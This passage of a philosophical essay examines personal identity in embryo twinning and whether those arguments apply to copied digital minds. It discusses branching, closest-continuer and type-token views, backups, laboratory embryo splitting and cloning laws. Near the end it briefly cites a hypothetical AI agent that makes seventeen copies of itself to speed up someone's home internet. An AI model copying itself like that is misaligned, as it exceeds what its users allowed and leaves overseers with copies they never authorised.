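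The same reasoning applies to the inner cell mass, because only some of its cells form the body, and which ones is not completely fixed when the mass forms. Lee concludes that none of us began before about day eight. If he is right, a destroyed zygote does not lose a future as a child, since it would never have been the child. His view also means that "Noman" does not name anyone, because the egg and sperm could have produced more than one person.

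The argument assumes that human cells are about as flexible as mouse cells, which is plausible but not certain. Lee needs only the possibility that other cells form the body, even if something in the zygote favours cells 1 to 6. The claim that Mae would not have been Lea is more disputable.

### Is the embryo more than its inner cells?

Colgrove (2026), in *Zygotes are Persisting Organisms*, defends conceptionism about most people. Like Lee, Colgrove accepts that identical twins were never zygotes. But Colgrove thinks Lee has mistaken the cells that will form the baby for the whole embryo, which also includes the outer cells and the embryo's coat, the zona pellucida. Colgrove argues that this coat, or something that does its job, is essential to the embryo in its first days.

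This changes which girls in the table count as the same individual. Thea's embryo keeps the original coat and receives some new outer cells, much as a patient receives donated organs, so Thea is still Lea. Shae's embryo needs a new coat, so it is a new embryo, and Shae is not Mae. Lee's argument that Lea and Mae were two girls therefore no longer works. Colgrove holds that they are the same girl, because one whole embryo develops without interruption in both situations. She would simply have turned out differently if other cells had formed her body.

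The coat is important to this reply. If what mattered were how many of the original sixteen cells an embryo keeps, Shae's embryo, with eight, would have a slightly better claim than Thea's, with seven.

Colgrove's case that the coat is part of the embryo is fairly good. Within 30 minutes of fertilisation, the coat changes to keep out other sperm, and it later protects the embryo on its way to the womb. The embryo sheds it after about four days, but Colgrove compares this to a crab moulting. By then the outer cells form a new boundary, so the embryo no longer needs the old one.

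It is harder to show that the coat is *essential*. Some embryos develop in the laboratory after technicians remove it. In one study of fertility patients, 37.5% of those who received coat-free embryos became pregnant, compared with 5.9% of those whose embryos kept their coats. Colgrove suggests that something else may do the coat's job, perhaps the fluid around the embryo. But if that fluid is essential, moving the embryo to fresh fluid seems to replace it with a different embryo. Colgrove's fallback is that removing the coat does end the embryo's existence, and that Lee is right about these unusual cases. The children who grow from such embryos would then never have been zygotes, even though the embryos lost nothing they needed to develop.

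Colgrove also says that moving all sixteen cells into another embryo's coat would create a new embryo, partly because the new coat comes from a different egg. That reason relies on origin essentialism, so readers persuaded by Kahn will not accept it.

Lee raises another objection to the idea that uninterrupted development preserves identity. Suppose a male embryo and a female embryo fuse. The result might be a boy or a girl, depending on which embryo supplies the inner cells, and in both cases development after the fusion would be uninterrupted. If the fused embryo is the child it becomes, the boy and the girl would be the same individual. Colgrove accepts this counterintuitive conclusion for at least some cases in which one embryo's coat survives, and compares the result to drastic gene editing. Lee says that such chimeras occur naturally in humans, though O'Keeffe and Mendz dispute the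 evidence.

Someone could keep Colgrove's main point without the claims about the coat. A child's body replaces much of its matter as she grows, and we don't usually say that she would have been someone else if she had eaten different food. Perhaps it matters just as little which of an embryo's cells form its body. Lea and Mae would then be the same girl, but Shae would still be a problem, because she grows from the cells that form Mae's body and can exist alongside Lea.

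### Are children plastic too?

Kahn replies to Lee in *Plasticity, Numerical Identity, and Transitivity* that the argument doesn't trouble people who think identity follows the soul, because the same soul could join whichever cells formed the body. He adds that the argument doesn't directly concern minds, since a zygote has no mental life for different cells to alter. He also notes that someone who opposes abortion could accept Lee's conclusion but hold that a zygote matters because a unique human life can develop from it. That person could still oppose abortion but would have to give up the claim that the child was once the zygote.

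Kahn's main objection is that the same reasoning would imply that hardly any adult was ever a child. He imagines a Jewish child in Nazi Germany. In one possible life, a loving family in the United States adopts her, and she grows up to own a bookshop. In another, she survives Auschwitz and joins Mossad to hunt down Nazis. Kahn thinks the two women are so unlike that, on a psychological theory of identity, they are different people. If so, the child can't be both of them and has no better claim to be one than the other, so she is neither. The same would be true of most children, since most could have turned out very differently.

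Kahn makes a similar point about objects that are still changing. A carver could turn a block of wood into a horse or a star. If the block is neither, then it seems that the half-carved object isn't the block either, and neither is any earlier stage. By the same reasoning, an embryo would not last from one moment to the next, because it is always developing.

These cases differ from Lea's, however. Lee's argument that Lea and Mae were two girls relied on a situation in which two girls, grown from the same groups of cells, are born side by side, not merely on how their lives or bodies would have differed. The bookseller and the agent can't meet, so it is more natural to say they are one woman who could have had either life, just as Kripke's Queen could have become a pauper. A psychological theory can agree, since each life is continuous with the child's.

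Kahn's own solution is to deny that identity is transitive for things that change. The zygote could then be Lea, and could have been Mae, without Lea being Mae. This would block the branching argument, but it would also remove the reason for denying that an embryo is both of the twins it becomes, or that Alice walks out in both Paris and Rome. Kahn argues for this solution from the examples of the bookseller and the carving, and if Lee can answer them, there is much less reason to accept such a serious drawback.

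### Can a rival decide who survives?

Others reject independence. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1981 theory that a later person is Alice if she continues Alice's life closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. If two people tie, neither is Alice. On this theory, the woman in Paris is Alice when the Rome machine fails but not when it works, so step 2 of the branching argument is false.

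This matches what many people would say about each case separately, but it makes the Paris woman's identity depend on events that never touch her. *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival* objects that the theory lets factors we would ordinarily consider irrelevant decide whether someone survives. It also suggests that people who think persons endure may be stuck with the theory, and quotes the philosopher Dean Zimmerman's advice to Christian materialists to "learn to live with" it. Slors defends the theory. He thinks facts outside a person help determine who she is, and that facts inside her can't solve the problem alone.

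Lee accepts that rival candidates sometimes matter. In the Ship of Theseus, if nobody had replaced the planks one by one, the ship rebuilt from the old planks would perhaps have been the original. But when there is also a continuously repaired ship, that ship may have the stronger claim, in which case the rebuilt one is not the original. Lee replies that repairing a ship and rebuilding it are different kinds of process, whereas the machines in Paris and Rome do exactly the same thing.

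A follower of Nozick could ask why this difference matters. If a better rival can prevent the rebuilt ship from being the original, it isn't clear why an equal rival couldn't. Lee can reply that a better claim gives a reason to prefer one ship, while an equal claim gives none. That explains why neither woman is Alice after a tie, but not why a woman without a rival should have to meet the same standard.

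### A file that could start on either of two machines

Now suppose that the engineer saves Ada's state on Monday night and shuts down the first machine for good. The file would start equally well on a new machine in Oslo or on an identical one in Lima. On Tuesday he starts it in Oslo, and nobody ever starts it in Lima. The branching argument can be used to decide whether the mind in Oslo is Ada:

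1. He could have started the file in both places. There would then have been two minds, since one could be switched off while the other went on running.
2. The two machines don't affect each other, so each could have run the very same mind without the other. This is the independence premise.
3. Starting only in Oslo and starting only in Lima would differ only in the time, the place and which hardware ran the program. So if the Oslo mind is Ada in the one case, the Lima mind is Ada in the other.
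4. They can't both be Ada.
5. So the mind in Oslo is not Ada, although there is no other mind with a claim to be her.

If this is right, Ada ended on Monday night, and no later use of the file will bring her back. The engineer can't avoid this result by deleting the file after starting it once, or by keeping only one machine, because someone could have started it elsewhere.

In this respect, the file is more like Alice's record than Dora's embryo. The argument doesn't apply to Dora because an embryo divides its cells between the twins when it splits, so a twin starts life differently from a child whose embryo stayed whole. When a file is started on two machines, each gets everything it would have got alone. The mind in Oslo therefore begins the same way whether or not there is another in Lima, and symmetry holds.

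Both possible minds would also have come from the same file, just as Betty and Chloe came from the same egg and sperm. Their shared origin doesn't make them one mind. An origin essentialist could tell them apart by counting the machine as part of each mind's origin, much as Betty's origin might include her own group of cells. But this would be hard to reconcile with the idea that one digital mind can move between machines, which is what makes it tempting to call the Oslo mind Ada.

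The argument assumes that minds endure. On the shared-stage account, Ada's time before the shutdown could be part of both later minds, and anyone who gives up transitivity can also resist step 4. For everyone else, the result depends on independence, which someone who accepts Nozick's view can deny by saying that starting the file once brings Ada back but starting it twice at the same moment does not.

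That answer is harder to accept when the two starts are years apart. Suppose the Oslo mind has run for ten years before somebody finds the old file and starts it in Lima. It would be strange if the Lima start meant that the Oslo mind had never been Ada, and just as strange if it meant that Ada ceased to exist that day while her program kept running undisturbed. Nozick's followers could say there is no tie, because ten years of continuous running give the Oslo mind the better claim to be Ada. But then they have to say how long a head start is needed, and whether one second is enough.

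## Which conclusions about twins carry over to a copied digital mind?

The Uehiro Centre's post on brain twinning considers C, a patient with an untreatable illness. He hopes to live on as a digital mind through Watanabe's procedure, which would separate the halves of his brain and give each an artificial partner. If C is a human organism, he dies of his illness, however closely the digital mind resembles him. If he is a mind, the post concludes that he is none of the three minds the procedure could leave, because he can't be all of them.

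The argument shows only that at most one of the three minds is C. It would rule out all three only if they had equally good claims to be him. But according to the post, the surgeons could also reconnect C's original halves, so that he had his old brain back and there was a digital mind as well. Most people would probably say he had survived and acquired a copy. That is closer to an embryo that loses one cell, which McMahan thinks survives, than to one that divides into equal halves.

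### Does being copyable stop a mind from being an individual?

Someone could adapt the twinning argument to Ada:

1. Nothing that could become two things of its own kind is an individual.
2. The engineer could copy Ada at any moment.
3. So Ada is not an individual.

Step 1 is no more plausible for digital minds than it was for embryos. Ada can be one mind until the engineer copies her, just as an amoeba is one amoeba until it divides.

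If step 1 is true, no digital mind is ever an individual, which is a more extreme result than the argument has for embryos. Embryos lose the ability to split by about day 14, so people who deny that an early embryo is an individual can still believe that every child is one. But the engineer can copy Ada on her last day as easily as on her first, even if she has worked for forty years and made lifelong friends.

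Some people may be happy to accept that about computers, but they might have to accept it about themselves too. The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, mentions that human identity may be impossible to copy, as an unknown quantum state is. If brains *can* be copied, step 1 implies that no adult has ever been an individual. It's hard to believe that our individuality depends on what physicists discover about scanning.

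Smith and Brogaard's condition is narrower, because it concerns only what a being can become "in and of itself". An engineer who copies Ada from a saved file is interfering from outside, so Ada meets the condition, while a program that could copy itself unaided would not. But the two programs might differ only in a setting that lets one of them write to another machine, and it would be strange if changing that setting stopped Ada from being an individual.

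The argument that Rohrbaugh finds in Anscombe doesn't apply to Ada either. It relies on the idea that a zygote is an early stage in making one or more human beings, but Ada already thinks and remembers. The argument might apply to a program that engineers are still building, if it has no mind yet.

### Minds and organisms

The replacement and budding accounts are about a living animal. To choose between them, we ask whether the embryo's cells keep working together and whether one half can repair itself. If a person is not an animal, the answers may be irrelevant to what happens when a person divides.

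McMahan has two arguments that we are not organisms. In one, you and your identical twin have an accident. It destroys your twin's brain and damages your body beyond repair, but your brain is unharmed. Surgeons move it into your twin's body. Most people think you would wake up in that body. But if you were an organism, you would be the dead organism the surgeons took the brain from, and the person who woke up would be your twin with a new brain.

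The other is his argument from two-headed conjoined twins, which doesn't need imaginary surgery. McMahan also considers a rarer condition in which one twin is fully developed and the other is little more than a head attached to the first twin's head. He counted eleven recorded cases. In one, in Egypt, the second head could smile and blink, though it is unclear whether it could think. McMahan says that if such a head contained a fully developed brain, there would be two people and only one organism.

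He concludes that each of us is the conscious part of an organism, which he calls an "embodied mind". On his view, we begin when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, between 22 and 28 weeks after conception. If so, Betty and Chloe began months after their embryo split, each with a brain of her own. Nobody would ever have gone through twinning, so it would not be a real-life example of a person dividing.

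In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson argues that we are probably animals, because the animal you see in the mirror is exactly your size and does everything you do. If you are that animal, nobody can upload you. A scan might leave the animal unharmed, injure it or destroy it, but it wouldn't move the animal into a computer. Olson thinks the same is true if you are a brain. So McMahan's arguments offer little support to people who hope to be uploaded. McMahan thinks you last as long as your brain is capable of consciousness, and a scan leaves your brain in your head.

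Ada was never an animal and has no brain, so this dispute doesn't settle what happens to her. A conclusion about twins applies to her only if the reasons for it are more general than biology. The argument that the embryo can't be both Betty and Chloe meets this condition because it is about identity. Facts about when cells specialise, or whether a detached half can recover, have no obvious equivalent in a program.

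### Old matter and new

When the embryo splits, each girl takes some of its cells, but when the engineer starts Ada's copy, no part of the first machine goes into the second. Olson thinks this difference is crucial. In his view, a material thing can replace all of its matter over time, as our bodies do, but not all at once. You can't send a stone or a dog by telegraph, because even the most detailed message transmits only a description.

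Betty and Chloe each meet this requirement, since each began with living parts of the embryo. This gives each girl a claim to identity that the copy on the second machine lacks, though it doesn't show that either girl is the embryo. If Ada is a material thing, such as the first machine or the working part of it, then the copy is somebody else, whether or not the first machine is still running.

It isn't obvious that Ada is a material thing. Computers routinely move a running program's data from one part of memory to another, and nobody thinks this ends the program. Olson also argues that people who believe in uploading can't say that the computer itself becomes a person. If it did, uploading would produce two people, the uploaded person and the computer. So anyone who thinks Ada could change machines must say that she is something a machine runs, and explain what kind of thing that is.

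In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin's survival would not make it harmless to kill Chalmers. So being organised exactly as Ada was is not enough to make the copy Ada.

But Chalmers also gives an argument for the other side. Suppose doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After one month he is surely still Dave, and no later month seems to make the difference. So he is still Dave after 100 months, when his brain is entirely electronic. The doctors could also make the same replacement over hours, minutes or seconds. It is hard to find a speed at which Dave would stop surviving, and replacing everything at once is the limit of the series.

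Olson doubts that anyone would accept gradual uploading but reject instant uploading, because he can't see what would explain the difference. His own rule seems to explain it, since gradual replacement keeps some of the old matter at every step. Chalmers thinks the best reply to his own argument is similar, that a person survives because of the intermediate stages. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He is inclined to think they would also survive instant uploading, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it.

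### Three ways to copy Ada

The engineer can use Monday's file in at least three ways. He can start it on the second machine and leave the first one running. He can delete Ada's program from the first machine and then start the file on the second. Or he can delete the program and start the file on two new machines.

The table applies the accounts of the embryo's fate to each case. It also includes Nozick's theory that the original is whichever later being continues her most closely, provided there is no tie. Where an account allows a mind to change machines, the table assumes that the file is enough to carry the mind.

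| Account | The original runs on beside the copy | The engineer deletes the original, then starts one copy | Two copies start from the file, with no original running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Ada ends, though her program never stopped | Unclear, because there is only one successor | Ada has ended, and both minds are new |
| Budding | Ada is on the first machine, and the copy is new | Ada has ended, and the copy is new | Both are new, or one is Ada and nothing explains which |
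| One being in two places | Ada is on both machines | Ada is on the second machine | Ada is on both new machines |
| Two from the start | Two minds shared one program until the copying | There was one mind, and it has moved | Two minds shared one program until the shutdown |
| Shared stage | Two minds have Monday in common | One life continues on the second machine | Two minds have Monday in common |
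| Later stage | Both can say "I was Ada" | The copy can say "I was Ada" | Both can say "I was Ada" |
| Closest continuer | Ada is on the first machine | The copy is Ada | Neither is Ada |

The replacement account is least believable when the original keeps running after being copied. Olson points out that, for all he knows, Martians are scanning his brain right now and using the scan to create a digital duplicate. If having two successors always ended a person's existence, he could cease to exist halfway through a sentence, and a new person would finish it without anyone noticing. Defenders can avoid this result by applying the account only to symmetrical splits.

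The fission problem is harder to avoid for people who think identity consists in psychological continuity, since the copy has as much of that as the original. They usually want to say that the original survives because her body, or her machine, carries on. Olson finds this arbitrary. If a person can survive without her old matter when there is only one candidate for being her, it's unclear why the matter should decide which one she is when there are two.

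Chalmers uses the same case to argue that a person does not survive uploading if the original is destroyed. He calls the man who keeps his brain BioDave and the upload DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends because he is Dave, which means that DigiDave is not Dave. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could make him Dave. On this argument, every entry in the middle column should be "Ada has ended".

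Nozick's followers would say that destroying the brain removes DigiDave's rival. Chalmers prefers a reply based on Parfit, that Dave survives as both men without being identical to either. He admits that this makes it awkward to explain why only BioDave should get the house. Chalmers also cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers a similar question, about a machine that destroys your body and builds a duplicate from new matter. 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive, and 31% towards the view that you would die.

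The timing of the deletion also matters. Suppose the engineer lets both programs run for a minute before he deletes the one on the first machine. On Nozick's theory, Ada is on the first machine during that minute, so deleting her program seems to kill her. If he had deleted it a minute earlier, she would have moved to the second machine. Splitting an embryo involves no such choice about timing.

Olson describes two groups that start the same file when nobody else is running. The British Wittgenstein Society has a scan of the philosopher's brain from shortly before his death and wants to question him about his work. Its members think he has suffered enough, so they decide to make a replica and question that instead. The Austrian society has the same scan but wants to bring back the man himself to attract visitors. The two societies could not do anything differently. If starting the file is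 enough to bring Wittgenstein back, there is no difference between bringing him back and making a replica of him.

This case is most like a symmetrical split of an embryo, because the two successors are alike in every way that could matter. The replacement account fits it well, though Ada ends because the engineer shuts her down, not because of the splitting. The file that remains also differs from a frozen embryo, which McMahan describes as neither alive nor dead. A frozen embryo is the embryo itself, which the clinic can thaw and let grow. The file can't be Ada in the same way, because it can exist while she is still running.

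The replacement account fits best when two copies start together, and the budding account when the original keeps running. Skrzypek wondered whether embryos might also split in more than one way. Biologists can't yet say how often each kind of split happens, but an engineer who copied Ada would know which method he used.

### Two lives with a shared past

The shared-stage account gives a tolerable answer in every column, and Olson thinks a theory of this kind is the best hope for people who believe in uploading. On such a theory, there is no deep difference between bringing Wittgenstein back and making a replica of him. The stages in the computer belong both to something born in 1889 and to something that has only just begun to exist, and we can choose which of the two to call a person.

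Olson thinks this makes it too easy for something to survive. On the version of the theory he discusses, any collection of things makes up a further thing, however scattered they are. So there is an object that consists of Olson until midnight and you after that. If he were going to be shot at dawn, that object's survival would be no comfort to him. The stages of a person's life must be connected in a special way, and Olson thinks this connection should give her reason to care about the later ones.

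Olson tests this by imagining that kidnappers scan his brain without harming it and create a digital duplicate of him. They will torture either the duplicate or the man with his body, and they let him choose which. If the duplicate's life continued his as much as the man's life did, he ought to be indifferent, even if he were completely selfish. But he would much rather they tortured the duplicate. He admits he may be mistaken about his own interests.

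Many people would share his preference, but it may come partly from having lived in one body all his life. Ada might have moved between machines hundreds of times. If the kidnappers offered her the choice, she might not care which machine she was on now, and it's hard to say she would be making a mistake.

### Walker's types and tokens

Walker uses the distinction between types and tokens to defend the idea that a person can branch. The word "the" appears many times on this page, and philosophers call each appearance a *token* of one *type*. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play has survived in millions of copies, and nobody asks which copy is the real *Hamlet*. Walker thinks a person is also a type, which many bodies or computers can embody.

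On this view, the mind on Ada's first machine is the same type and the same token as Monday's Ada, while the copy is only the same type. If the engineer deletes the original and starts a thousand copies, the token is gone but the type survives in each of them. Walker thinks it would be arbitrary to say that exactly one of the copies was Ada.

To show that the type matters, Walker describes aliens who tell you that you will have a stroke tonight and lose many of your memories and much of your intelligence. They can make a perfect replica of you without the faulty arteries, but only one of the two bodies can survive. Most people he has asked would rather the replica survived. He tells them to choose selfishly, but it's hard to know whether they do, because they may care about their families or about somebody finishing their work.

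Identical twins don't support Walker's view. Betty and Chloe are two tokens of one genetic type, and nobody thinks that Chloe survives her own death because Betty is alive. Walker could reply that he means a psychological type, and that twins have different memories and personalities. But Chalmers imagines a twin who shares even those, and he thinks that the twin's survival would be a consolation at most.

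Olson objects to a stronger view, that a person is a pattern. He argues that people change, for example by falling asleep and waking up, but patterns can't. If you rearrange chairs from a square into a circle, the square doesn't become circular. The chairs just form a different pattern. Walker can reply that the tokens are what fall asleep and wake up. But then the token is also what thinks and feels, and the engineer destroys it when he deletes the program. The type then seems to survive only in the way that *Hamlet* survives when your copy burns.

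People also change in a way that plays do not. After a year apart, Ada's two successors will have different memories and perhaps different opinions. If they are still the same type, we need to know how different they could become before they were different types. If they aren't, it's unclear why Ada herself is the same type as she was last year.

### Restoring someone from a backup

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines two artificial people, Shriya and Alaleh, who pay for a backup every year. Shriya dies in a parachuting accident in August, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a backup made in March. She feels as though she fell asleep in March and woke up in August. She has missed five months, so she will have to retake her knitting course.

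Schwitzgebel thinks this is so unlike ordinary death that it deserves a different word. But if Shriya's last backup were ten years old, the loss would be more serious, and if the backup dated from when she was five, the loss would be much more like death. He concludes that "death" and "same person" would become matters of degree. The new Shriya should perhaps keep a promise that the old one made four months after the backup, but probably not if the backup is five years old.

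This shows that Shriya's loss is a matter of degree, but it doesn't follow that being Shriya comes in degrees. If a woman woke from an accident with no memory of the last ten years, we would say that she had lost a great deal, but we wouldn't doubt that she was the same woman. Someone could say the same about the new Shriya.

Another of Schwitzgebel's examples counts against this reply. Suppose the old Shriya committed a crime in July. The new Shriya could point out that if someone had installed the March backup in a second body immediately, nobody would blame the woman in that body for what Shriya did in July. The only difference is that her backup was installed later. If the earlier copy would have been somebody else, it's hard to see how the delay could make the later one Shriya. This is close to the branching argument, and it suggests that the new Shriya is a new person even if the backup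 was only a day old.

Walker has a practical reason to resist that conclusion. He imagines that two inventors of a replicating machine, McCoy and Hatfield, want to kill each other. McCoy believes he would survive as a replica. If the law treats every replica as a new person, he can kill Hatfield, step into the machine and come out legally innocent. Walker concludes that the law should hold replicas responsible for the original's crimes, and that such practical considerations may settle who someone is if metaphysics can't. These are good reasons for a law, but the law could hold a copy responsible without the copy and the original being the same person, just as a company can inherit the debts of a firm it buys.

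In *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, a draft whose arguments he didn't find entirely convincing, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2006) describes a stranger problem with backups. Two people happen to have exactly the same mental states. Someone scans and destroys their brains, then saves the scans. Because the files match, the storage software keeps only one, with a note that there were two. If someone later starts the file twice, it's unclear which new person continues which old one. Twins don't have this problem, because each has her own cells from the moment of the split.

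Pruss also imagines a machine that reads two brains bit by bit and writes a third. When the bits differ, a switch determines which brain's bit it copies. If the brains match, the switch is never used. But on a theory that identifies a person with whoever inherits her mental states, the position of the switch still seems to decide who survives. Pruss finds this absurd and takes it as evidence against such theories. Their defenders could say that both people survive through the third brain in the sense that matters to Parfit. Pruss replies that if the switch favours the first brain, the match with the second person is only a coincidence.

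### A thousand Adas

Identical twins usually come in pairs, but an engineer could run Ada's file a thousand times. Kent uses a thought experiment to examine how much value these repeated runs would have. Alice and several other 21-year-olds are dying of a disease that has left their brains intact. Scientists can scan them and let them live out good lives in simulations that have no effect on anything outside. They can run Alice's life *N* times or run *N* different people's lives once each. The simulations are deterministic, so every run of Alice's life is exactly the same.

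If each life has value *V*, then *N* runs of Alice's life and *N* different lives are both worth *NV*. Running Alice's life repeatedly would probably be cheaper, because it needs only one scan, so it seems better. Kent finds this hard to accept and distinguishes two ways of rejecting it. *Replication inferiority* is the view that *N* runs of one life are worth less than *N* different lives. *Replication futility* is the view that they are worth no more than a single run. He thinks the case for inferiority may have something to do with fairness, since one person gets *N* lives and the others get none. That reason assumes that every run is Alice, as Kent does for simplicity.

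Repeating a run may be futile because the runs may not be separate lives. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the processing may not matter. Kent imagines dividing every wire in a computer lengthwise and asks whether one computation is then going on or several. It would be odd to conclude that a computer with thicker wires holds more minds.

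So it was hard to believe that Betty and Chloe were one being in two places, but this is a serious possibility for two Adas who run in perfect step, because neither can be asleep while the other is awake. If there is only one mind, the engineer can switch off one of the machines without killing anybody. If there are two, he kills one of them, though their thoughts beforehand would be the same in either case. The possibility disappears once the machines receive different inputs, because then one Ada can be sad while the other is happy.

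Kent discusses only lives that are worth living, and futility is harder to accept about suffering. If repeating a life adds nothing, then torturing a thousand identical Adas is no worse than torturing one. Someone who believes there is only one mind may accept this, but someone who thinks there are a thousand minds, each in agony, has no obvious reason to.

He also argues that tiny differences can't matter much. If one run differs from the rest only because a dot in Alice's vision was briefly a slightly different shade, it would be strange for that run to be worth a whole extra life. So if exact copies add little value, near-copies must add little too. Kent worries that if there is a limit to how different lives can be, a large enough population will include some that are almost the same, and he asks whether the lives of worker ants or sheep already are. He warns against applying the idea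 to people alive today, whom he thinks we should treat as completely unlike one another for this purpose.

Twins are a good test of that warning. Betty and Chloe have the same genes and may have grown up in the same bedroom, but nobody thinks Chloe's life is worth less because it resembles Betty's. If likeness reduces the value of a life, it must do so only when two lives are far more alike than those of twins. Ada's copies would start out that much alike and then grow apart, so on this view each of their lives would become more valuable as they did different things.

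## How are twins made on purpose judged, and does the same hold for copies?

Betty and Chloe are two people because an embryo happened to split, and nobody has to justify that. An engineer who copies Ada does so on purpose, so embryos that scientists have split on purpose may be a better comparison. Ethicists and lawmakers have argued about such splitting since 1993.

### Splitting embryos in the laboratory

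In October 1993, the reproductive biologist Jerry Hall told a conference in Montreal that his team at George Washington University had made several human embryos out of one. According to BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, Hall and Robert Stillman, who directed the IVF clinic, separated 17 embryos of two to eight cells into 48 single cells. They then gave each cell an artificial coat of sodium alginate, a gel, to replace the natural coat that holds a young embryo together.

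Cells from eight-cell embryos never grew into clusters of more than eight cells, cells from four-cell embryos stopped at 16, and cells from two-cell embryos reached about 32. The team discarded all the clusters six days after fertilisation. The *Report on Human Cloning through Embryo Splitting* explains that none could have become a baby, because the original embryos were abnormal and could not implant.

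Hall wanted to help IVF patients who produce few embryos, since splitting one would give them another chance of pregnancy. Farmers already benefit from the technique. In *Cloning and Embryo Splitting in Mammalians* (2021), Rahbaran, Razeghian and colleagues report that 36% of sheep embryos split at the two- to four-cell stage developed fully after transfer. Chan and colleagues reported the birth of a rhesus monkey from a split embryo, but splitting has worked less well in monkeys than in livestock. Rahbaran and colleagues estimate that transferring two split monkey embryos leads to a pregnancy 25–40% of the time and to twins less than 15% of the time.

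Human embryos split on purpose have stayed in the dish. Noli split 88 embryos into 176 for a thesis on whether the twins were as good as embryos created by fertilisation. *Quality of Blastocysts Created by Embryo Splitting* cites a finding that most cells in such twin blastocysts had markers of both the inner cell mass and the outer layer, which may mean they had not specialised properly. For now, this is a good reason not to try for a baby this way. It hardly applies to Ada, because the engineer can compare her copy's file with the original bit by bit before he starts the copy.

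### What the authorities decided

The experiment won a prize at the conference and put Hall and Stillman on television ten days later. It's unclear whether they had permission for the study. BioWorld reported that the university's review board had cleared it, but Rahbaran and colleagues write that no valid board had approved it and that the team received a reprimand. Both accounts may be true if the university later decided that the approval was inadequate.

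Anyone who wanted to continue had little guidance. Joe Massey, a fertility doctor in Atlanta who had studied twinning in abnormal embryos, had asked the American Fertility Society's ethics committee for advice the previous winter. The committee referred him to a national advisory board, which declined to help because his work had no federal funding. After Hall's announcement, the society said that the technique might someday benefit infertile couples but raised ethical questions that required national guidelines. The society, now the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, later published an ethics statement on splitting embryos to treat infertility.

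The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any attempt to create a human being with the same genes as another, alive or dead. Its preamble acknowledges that embryos also split naturally. The protocol binds only countries that ratify it. Britain did not sign because it had not yet signed the underlying convention, but a health department spokeswoman told Laurance, the *Independent*'s health editor, that British law already prohibited human reproductive cloning.

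The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) confirms that the protocol's ban covers embryo splitting, but leaves each country to define "human being". What the protocol prohibits may therefore depend on when a human being begins, which conceptionists and their critics dispute. If a human being begins at fertilisation, a scientist who splits a healthy embryo in a dish has already created two identical human beings, but if a human being begins later, the scientist may have done nothing that the protocol prohibits.

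Under Singapore's *Human Cloning and Other Prohibited Practices Act 2004*, anyone who places a "human embryo clone" in a human body faces up to ten years in prison. The Act defines a clone as a genetic copy of "another living or dead human" and exempts embryos created by fertilisation unless they result from splitting. Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002* contains a similar offence, and its definitions also single out embryo splitting.

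Suppose a doctor in Singapore splits an embryo and puts both halves in the womb on the same day. Each half is a copy of the other, but it is a copy of another living human only if an embryo is already a human. If the doctor freezes one half until the other has been born, the frozen half is clearly a copy of a living human.

New Zealand's *Human Assisted Reproductive Technology Act 2004*, as it stood in June 2026, at first seems more lenient. It prohibits making cloned embryos for reproduction but exempts splitting an embryo formed by egg and sperm. A separate item prohibits implanting a cloned embryo, without repeating the exemption. Since the Act's definition of a cloned embryo includes a genetic copy of another embryo, the wording may allow a doctor to make twins but not to implant them. A court might well decide that Parliament didn't intend this.

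### Do we have an interest in being unique?

The Council of Europe's report gives two main reasons for the ban on cloning: it lets somebody else determine a person's genes in advance, and it treats the person as an instrument for other people's purposes. The report says everyone has an interest in keeping the "essentially random nature" of their genes.

The point about genes applies to cloning from an adult's cell, where the person who orders the clone knows whose genes the child will have, but not to splitting an embryo. The genes of Betty and Chloe's embryo came together by chance when the egg and sperm met. If a doctor had split the embryo a few days later, the girls' genes would have been just as random, and the doctor would have decided only how many girls had them.

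Nor does sharing a genome seem to be a misfortune. The Council of Europe's report says the protocol does not intend to discriminate against natural twins, and if having a genetic double were a serious harm, we would have to pity them. If an outcome is harmless when it happens by chance but wrong to bring about, the wrong must lie in the reasons for doing it. Massey pointed out that infertile couples would transfer the split embryos in the hope of having one child, with occasional twins as a side effect. Their reasons are the same as those of other IVF patients. The report says that even if someone could clone a person without treating the child as an instrument, this wouldn't be a sufficient justification. Its only supporting argument is the one about random genes, which doesn't apply to split embryos.

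Ada's copy is in a different position. The engineer determines the copy's initial memories, opinions and tastes, as well as whatever plays the role of her genes. Whether this wrongs the copy probably depends on whether Ada agreed to it. An embryo can't consent to splitting, but Ada can consent to being copied, and the copy will remember whether she agreed or refused.

Some people think that an AI system couldn't be a person if someone could duplicate it. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), Schwitzgebel answers that an AI system might depend on fragile or uncontrollable processes that nobody can duplicate, and that the objection puts too much value on being impossible to duplicate. Twins support the second reply as far as genes are concerned. But Ada could have a practical interest in uniqueness that Betty doesn't. Betty's training as a surgeon doesn't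 make Chloe one, but if the engineer makes a thousand copies of Ada, each can do her job exactly as well as she can, and her wages may fall to the lowest any of them will accept. Embryo splitting can't create competitors on that scale, since the *Report on Human Cloning through Embryo Splitting* puts the limit at about four viable embryos from one.

The Council of Europe's worry about treating people as instruments is also more serious for copies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up somebody's home internet. They don't suppose that the copies have feelings. But if the copies were like Ada, seventeen people would have been created to do a chore, and someone would have to decide whether to delete them. Schwitzgebel argues that we would owe more to humanlike AI systems than to human strangers, because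 we would be responsible for their existence and largely responsible for whether they were happy, much as parents are. On that view, whoever made the copies couldn't simply switch them off once the job was done.

### A twin in the freezer

A doctor who splits an embryo doesn't have to transfer both halves at once. Rahbaran and colleagues list several uses for the other half. The clinic could freeze it for a later pregnancy, or test it for genetic disease and let the first half develop. If the child later needed a transplant, the laboratory could use the stored twin to grow tissue.

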